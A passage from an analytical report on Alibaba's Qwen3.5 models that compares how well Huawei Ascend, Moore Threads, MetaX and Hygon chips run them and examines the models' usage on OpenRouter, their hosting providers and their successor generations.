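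Reusing shared prompts is difficult too. On the 27B, the plugin may store prompts in blocks of about 2,048 tokens, in which case it can't reuse a shared opening shorter than that. For the 397B-A17B, the guide's setup turns reuse off when separate servers process prompts and generate answers, because of an unresolved bug. Linear attention makes reuse harder on any chip, so the difficulty isn't entirely due to Ascend.

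A combined kernel for the experts normally speeds up the 397B-A17B, but it can reduce speed or accuracy under some loads, and the guide tells operators to switch it off and compare. On the smaller Atlas cards, multi-token prediction works best with one guess per pass instead of three.

Installation mistakes are also easy to make. On 7 May, github_36141363 (2026) reported in *Qwen3.5-0.8B Ascend NPU 适配验证报告* a failed attempt to run the smallest model on an A3 server. The installed package was for the A2, so the check stopped before testing the model. The failure wasn't a fault in Qwen3.5 support, but NVIDIA users are less likely to need a different package for each server generation.

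### MetaX and Hygon

MetaX maintains its own vLLM plugin. Its list of tested models, *Supported Models*, in a copy from July 2026, includes Qwen3-Next and Qwen3-VL but not Qwen3.5. Qwen3.5 takes its attention design from Qwen3-Next and its vision encoder from Qwen3-VL, so MetaX had already tested the most important parts separately.

The missing entry is only weak evidence that MetaX didn't support Qwen3.5, because the list seems out of date. MetaX announced full support for Google's Gemma 4 in May, but the July copy of the list doesn't include any Gemma model. In March, the company also released a version of the plugin for vLLM 0.17. vLLM itself has supported at least the 35B-A3B since version 0.17, so the plugin may have been able to run Qwen3.5 without any announcement from MetaX.

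The closest thing to an outside test used a later model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A user's report on GitLink, a Chinese code-hosting site, describes three attempts on MetaX's C500:

- Qwen's official 8-bit version failed because MetaX's software didn't support the FP8 format.
- An 8-bit version made for Ascend ran out of memory. MetaX's software didn't recognise the compression and treated the model as uncompressed.
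- A version prepared for MetaX by FlagRelease ran on two C500 cards, and the user found no sign of the model repeating itself in a loop.

A compressed version of the model that MetaX's software could read would have needed much less hardware. At 16 bits, the model's 35 billion parameters take up about 70 GB, slightly too much for one 64 GB card, but at 8 bits they would fit easily. A buyer who assumed that the official compressed version would work might order only half the cards they need.

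The test makes it likely that the C500 can run Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which is closely related to the tested model and the same size. It doesn't include a speed comparable with other chips', and it doesn't count as a MetaX claim about Qwen3.5. MetaX therefore has no confirmed level on the five-step scale for this model family.

There is even less evidence for Hygon, which doesn't seem to have announced support for Qwen3.5. It did announce release-day support for GLM-5, claiming high throughput and low latency on its DCUs with its DTK software, but it gave no figures. Running GLM-5 also doesn't prove that Hygon has kernels for Gated DeltaNet, which Qwen3.5 uses. Hygon may support Qwen3.5 for private customers, but it has no level on the scale either.

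### Does quick adaptation show mature software?

Moore Threads said its announcement showed that its software had matured, and pointed to GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 as other recent models it had adapted quickly. The argument has some merit, because a company whose compiler failed on every new kernel couldn't keep up with several large models in one month. Ascend's record is better evidence of maturing software, because outsiders can follow its progress from a separate container in February to public code in March and later to smaller cards.

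But quick adaptation also depends on the code Qwen and the engine developers publish before a release. Getting a model to start mainly shows that the chip maker's software is compatible with code written for NVIDIA's GPUs. That compatibility is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't mean the chip runs the model efficiently.

AMD's release-day setup worked but was far slower than the later ones SemiAnalysis tested. There is no reason to think Moore Threads did better in a single day, and it published no speeds for that setup or any later one.

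I think the favourable reading is mostly right for inference on Huawei's chips. Ascend chips run Qwen3.5 models from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, and the published settings are detailed enough to test. We don't yet know whether they run the models cheaply. The speed figures come from developers working on Ascend software, and no independent firm seems to have tested Qwen3.5 on Ascend, Moore Threads, MetaX or Hygon chips as thoroughly as SemiAnalysis tested it on AMD's and NVIDIA's.

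A buyer who can't get NVIDIA chips may care less about how an alternative compares with NVIDIA than about whether it runs the model reliably. Ascend's guides give such a buyer a lot of information, but a Moore Threads customer would have to ask for a demonstration.

### How the four companies compare

| | Huawei | Moore Threads | MetaX | Hygon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dated evidence for Qwen3.5 | Late February 2026 (tutorials), 17 March (upstream guide) | 17 February 2026 (announcement) | None found | None found |
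| Hardware | Atlas 800 A2 and A3, 950DT, Atlas 300I Duo and 200I Pro | MTT S5000 | C500, with the later Qwen3.6 only | DCU, with GLM-5 only |
| Qwen3.5 models | 397B-A17B, 122B-A10B, 35B-A3B, 27B, 9B, 4B, 2B | Not named, presumably 397B-A17B | None confirmed | None confirmed |
| Software | vllm-ascend, SGLang | MUSA C, Triton-MUSA, muDNN, MATE | vLLM plugin | DTK |
| Number formats | 16-bit, 8-bit, 4-bit | 16-bit, 4-bit (claimed) | No FP8 in the Qwen3.6 test | Not stated |
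| Accuracy | 96.74% on GSM8K (397B-A17B at 8 bits) | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Speed | 50 tokens per second for each of 160 users on eight A3 cards (397B-A17B, short texts) | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Training | Through ModelScope's toolkit, no results found | Claimed, no example | No evidence | No evidence |
| Level reached | 4, measurements | 1, announcement | None confirmed | None confirmed |

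## Is Qwen3.5 used in practice, and did its use last?

People run Qwen3.5, and several companies were still selling access to it in November 2026, nine months after its release. But none of its models appears in the usage rankings below, and no company outside the AI industry seems to have said publicly that it relies on Qwen3.5. Much of the use probably happens on private computers, where nobody counts it.

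### What OpenRouter measures

The most useful public data come from OpenRouter, a service that forwards customers' requests to hundreds of models hosted by different companies. It ranks models by the tokens they process, counting both prompts and answers. Token counts are better evidence of use than download counts, because a model has to run to process a token.

OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) leaves out requests that customers keep private and any traffic that goes straight to a developer's own service, such as Alibaba's Model Studio. It also ranks each variant separately, so the free and paid versions of one model hold different places. Token counts don't measure how many people use a model, because a coding agent that rereads a long file at every step can process more tokens than thousands of users with short questions.

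Qwen was well behind DeepSeek on OpenRouter before Qwen3.5 came out. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that DeepSeek's open models processed 14.37 trillion tokens between November 2024 and November 2025. Qwen came second with 5.59 trillion and Meta's Llama third with 3.96 trillion. On Hugging Face, however, Qwen had more than five times as many downloads as DeepSeek at the start of 2026.

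Lambert and Brand obtained monthly figures from OpenRouter for their ATOM Report. In January 2026, DeepSeek had 31.1% of open-model tokens and Xiaomi had 27.2%. The figures cover only the ten most used open models each month, so a developer whose traffic is spread over many models can be missing from them. Meta's share, for example, drops to zero in August 2025. Some people must still have been using Llama, so presumably no Llama model made the top ten.

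The series also ends before Qwen3.5 came out, and shares on OpenRouter change too fast for January's figures to predict later months well. For example, Xiaomi's 27.2% share came from MiMo-V2-Flash, which it had released only in December.

### Qwen3.5's traffic after February

The available rankings from after the release don't include a single Qwen3.5 model:

| Period in 2026 | Places covered | Qwen models |
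|---|---|---|
| 16–22 March | Top nine | None |
| 30 March–5 April | Top six | Qwen3.6 Plus (free), first; Qwen3.6 Plus Preview, third |
| July | Top six | None |
| Up to 15 September | Top ten | None |
| 16–22 November | Top nine | None named, one place unidentified |

The March ranking is the most relevant because Qwen3.5 was then about a month old and still Alibaba's newest generation. Lv (2026), in *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage*, reported that five of the top nine models were Chinese, from Xiaomi, StepFun (the maker of Step 3.5 Flash), MiniMax, DeepSeek and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu).

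Two weeks later Qwen was in first place, but with a newer model, the free version of Qwen3.6-Plus. It processed 4.6 trillion tokens in the week of its launch, according to CCPIT's *Chinese AI models take top six spots in global usage rankings* (2026). Qwen had lost the lead by July, when the six most used models came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu, according to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*.

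In *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*, 刘 (2026) names five of the six Chinese models in the top nine for November and gives a combined total for all six. Subtracting the figures for the five named models leaves about 4.1 trillion tokens for the sixth. That model could be a newer Qwen model, but the figures for individual models make it very unlikely to be Qwen3.5.

The usage figures here come from OpenRouter's page for each model, or from other websites' copies of those pages, so the dates are approximate. OpenRouter's page for the hosted Qwen3.5-Plus listed about 1.6 billion tokens on one day in early March. Copies of its page for the open 397B-A17B listed about 10.4 billion tokens in a day around April and ranked the model 33rd by weekly use around May. Also around May, OpenRouter processed 59.2 billion tokens a week with the 35B-A3B and, according to a copy of the 27B's page, 30.7 billion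 with that model.

At its April rate, the 397B-A17B would have processed about 73 billion tokens a week, less than 2% of what the free Qwen3.6-Plus processed in its launch week. The tenth-placed model in the September ranking, which appears to cover a single week, processed 2.43 trillion tokens, about 33 times the 397B-A17B's weekly rate.

Still, 33rd out of several hundred models is respectable for a paid model. About 92% of its tokens were input, which suggests that people used it mainly for long documents or for agents that reread their earlier work, but one day of data isn't enough to confirm this.

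This traffic needs little hardware. Averaged over the day, 10.4 billion tokens is about 120,000 per second. In August, vLLM's developers reached 25,000 per second per GPU with a similar mix of input and output, so about five of those GPUs could have handled the average load. A real service needs more, because demand has peaks and few operators tune their systems so carefully. But one company with a few servers of its own could match the traffic of all OpenRouter's customers combined without appearing in any public count.

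### Why Qwen leads in downloads but not here

Part of the difference comes from small models, which account for most of Qwen's downloads. Someone who runs the 4B on a laptop has no reason to send requests through OpenRouter. People use hosting companies mainly for large models that they can't easily run themselves, and DeepSeek has long been ahead of Qwen in that market.

Within the Qwen3.5 family, the 9B also had far more downloads than the 397B-A17B but less use on OpenRouter. In spring, OpenRouter ranked the 9B 100th by weekly use on its *Qwen* page for the model, far below the 397B-A17B. This may be because people run the 9B on their own machines, although automated tests could also explain its high download count.

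Qwen's traffic is also divided among an unusually large number of models. A late-April copy of OpenRouter's *Qwen* overview page listed 73. The family can therefore process a lot of tokens without any one model ranking in the top ten.

Poor quality is a less convincing explanation, at least for the newer models. In September, OpenRouter listed Qwen3.8 Max level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at the top of a capability index, yet no Qwen model was among the ten most used.

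Lambert and Brand write that all the usage data available to them correlate strongly with Hub downloads. This seems right for countries, since Chinese models led in downloads and had 72.7% of open-model tokens in January. The correlation is much less reliable for individual model developers. Xiaomi went from nothing to more than a quarter of the tokens without a comparable rise in downloads, and Qwen led DeepSeek in downloads but not in usage on OpenRouter.

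### Who runs it

Hosting companies are the only businesses that can be named with confidence as using Qwen3.5. In late November, OpenRouter's Qwen page for the 397B-A17B listed five: DeepInfra, Alibaba Cloud, Parasail, StreamLake and Venice. Earlier that month, OpenRouter listed seven for the 35B-A3B. It lists six for the 9B, including Together AI.

Several companies hosted the 35B-A3B on OpenRouter, but one processed 84.9% of its tokens there, and two of the others processed 0.1% or less.

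Doubleword, a company that runs open models for its customers, gave an early account of use. Arik (2026) wrote in *Doubleword Weekly Update* on 27 February that the company had added the 397B-A17B and two older models the week before, and that many users were already running them for AI agents and for extracting data from documents. If the company's account is accurate, Qwen3.5 had paying users within two weeks of its release, but the post gives no numbers and doesn't separate use of the three models.

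The evidence that ordinary businesses use Qwen3.5 is weaker. 龙 cites a June report by the Swiss bank UBS about a large global bank that runs Qwen on its own premises to limit its spending on Claude and other expensive models. OpenRouter doesn't record this kind of use, but 龙 doesn't name the bank or the Qwen version. 龙 also reports that Amazon's cloud service Bedrock offers Qwen models, but doesn't say which versions.

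Companies that build products on open models often have little reason to disclose which one they chose. Interconnects mentions that the coding company Cursor fine-tuned its Composer model from a large Chinese mixture-of-experts model, but doesn't name the model. The shortage of named users is therefore only weak evidence that businesses avoid Qwen3.5.

### Did the use last?

The best evidence that use of Qwen3.5 lasted is that hosts still offered the 397B-A17B model in November. Each host has to set aside several expensive GPUs for it, and few would do that for long without paying customers. Token counts for individual Qwen3.5 models end around May, and Qwen3.5 was never in the top-ten lists, so neither source shows whether traffic continued.

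There are also signs of decline. A slightly earlier copy of OpenRouter's *Qwen* page listed eight hosts for the 397B-A17B, including AtlasCloud, GMICloud and NovitaAI, which had either dropped the model or gone offline by the time of the later copy. Judging by their prices, these three had handled only about 3% of the model's tokens, so losing them would have made little difference to customers.

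Price is one reason to keep using Qwen3.5. The cheapest host charged $0.39 per million input tokens, about a quarter of the $1.50 that Alibaba charges for its new flagship, Qwen4-Max. However, Qwen3.5 is now out of date for difficult agent work. On Terminal-Bench, which tests whether an AI agent can complete tasks through a computer's command line, the 397B-A17B model solved 51.3% of the tasks in version 2.1 but none in version 4.0.

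Downloads of the 4B model also held up. The September figure, the latest available for any Qwen3.5 model, was about 7.3 million in a month, but automated tests may account for much of it.

### The successors

Qwen3.5 was Alibaba's newest generation for only about six weeks. Qwen3.6-Plus came out on 2 April, a month after the last Qwen3.5 models.

| Generation | First dated release in 2026 | Models with open weights |
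|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 2 April (Qwen3.6-Plus) | At least the 35B-A3B |
| Qwen3.7 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Qwen3.8 | August | 27B, Flash-Next and 2.4T-A95B |
| Qwen4 | 16 November (Qwen4-Max) | 35B-A3B, from 4 December |

Alibaba didn't stop supporting Qwen3.5 as soon as Qwen3.6 appeared. OpenRouter's overview page from late April lists a version of the hosted Qwen3.5-Plus dated 20 April, more than two weeks after Qwen3.6-Plus.

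*Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reported that Alibaba offers its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen4 flagship only as a service, unlike earlier flagships. On the same day, 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reported that Alibaba planned to release the small and medium-sized Qwen4 models openly, one after another.

Qwen4-35B-A3B could take over much of Qwen3.5's remaining use. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes it as meant for local use, coding and long texts. It has the same total and active parameter counts as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the most downloaded Qwen3.5 model in the ATOM Report. According to 东方财富网's *阿里开源Qwen4中等尺寸模型* (2026), a quantised version runs on a single graphics card. People who run the older model can probably switch without buying new hardware once the inference engines support the new architecture.

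Users of the 397B-A17B have less reason to switch to a newer Qwen model, because no open Qwen4 model of that size exists yet and the open 2.4T-A95B from the Qwen3.8 generation is six times as large. I expect the 35B-A3B to lose users to Qwen4 sooner than the 397B-A17B, although users of the larger model can also switch to another company's model.

### Possible curbs and charges

TNW reported in August that Beijing was considering curbs on overseas access to China's best models, and that Alibaba wanted to charge the heaviest users of its open models. The article has only one sentence on each plan, so it is unclear which models the curbs would cover or how much use would trigger a charge.

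It is also unclear whether Beijing has decided anything since. Alibaba was still publishing weights on 4 December, so a ban on all open model releases can't have been in force then. Beijing could still have restricted only the most capable models, or could do so later. Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed would be consistent with such a rule, but the company could also have kept its best model closed so that it could sell access to it.

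Alibaba may already have started acting on the second plan, since the largest Qwen3.8 model and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next both have stricter terms than Qwen3.5. That is a guess, because neither set of terms has been linked to the plan TNW describes.

Neither measure would have much effect on the Qwen3.5 copies people already have. The Apache 2.0 licence is irrevocable, so Alibaba can't start charging for those files. A curb could stop Alibaba from serving the model abroad or uploading new versions, but hosts elsewhere could keep running their copies.

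Qwen3.5 might stay in use longer if Alibaba charges for newer models. Alibaba might charge heavy users, such as a hosting company that processes billions of tokens a day, but they could still run Qwen3.5 without a fee. This benefit would shrink as Qwen3.5 fell further behind newer models, and DeepSeek and Z.ai also offer large models under permissive licences.
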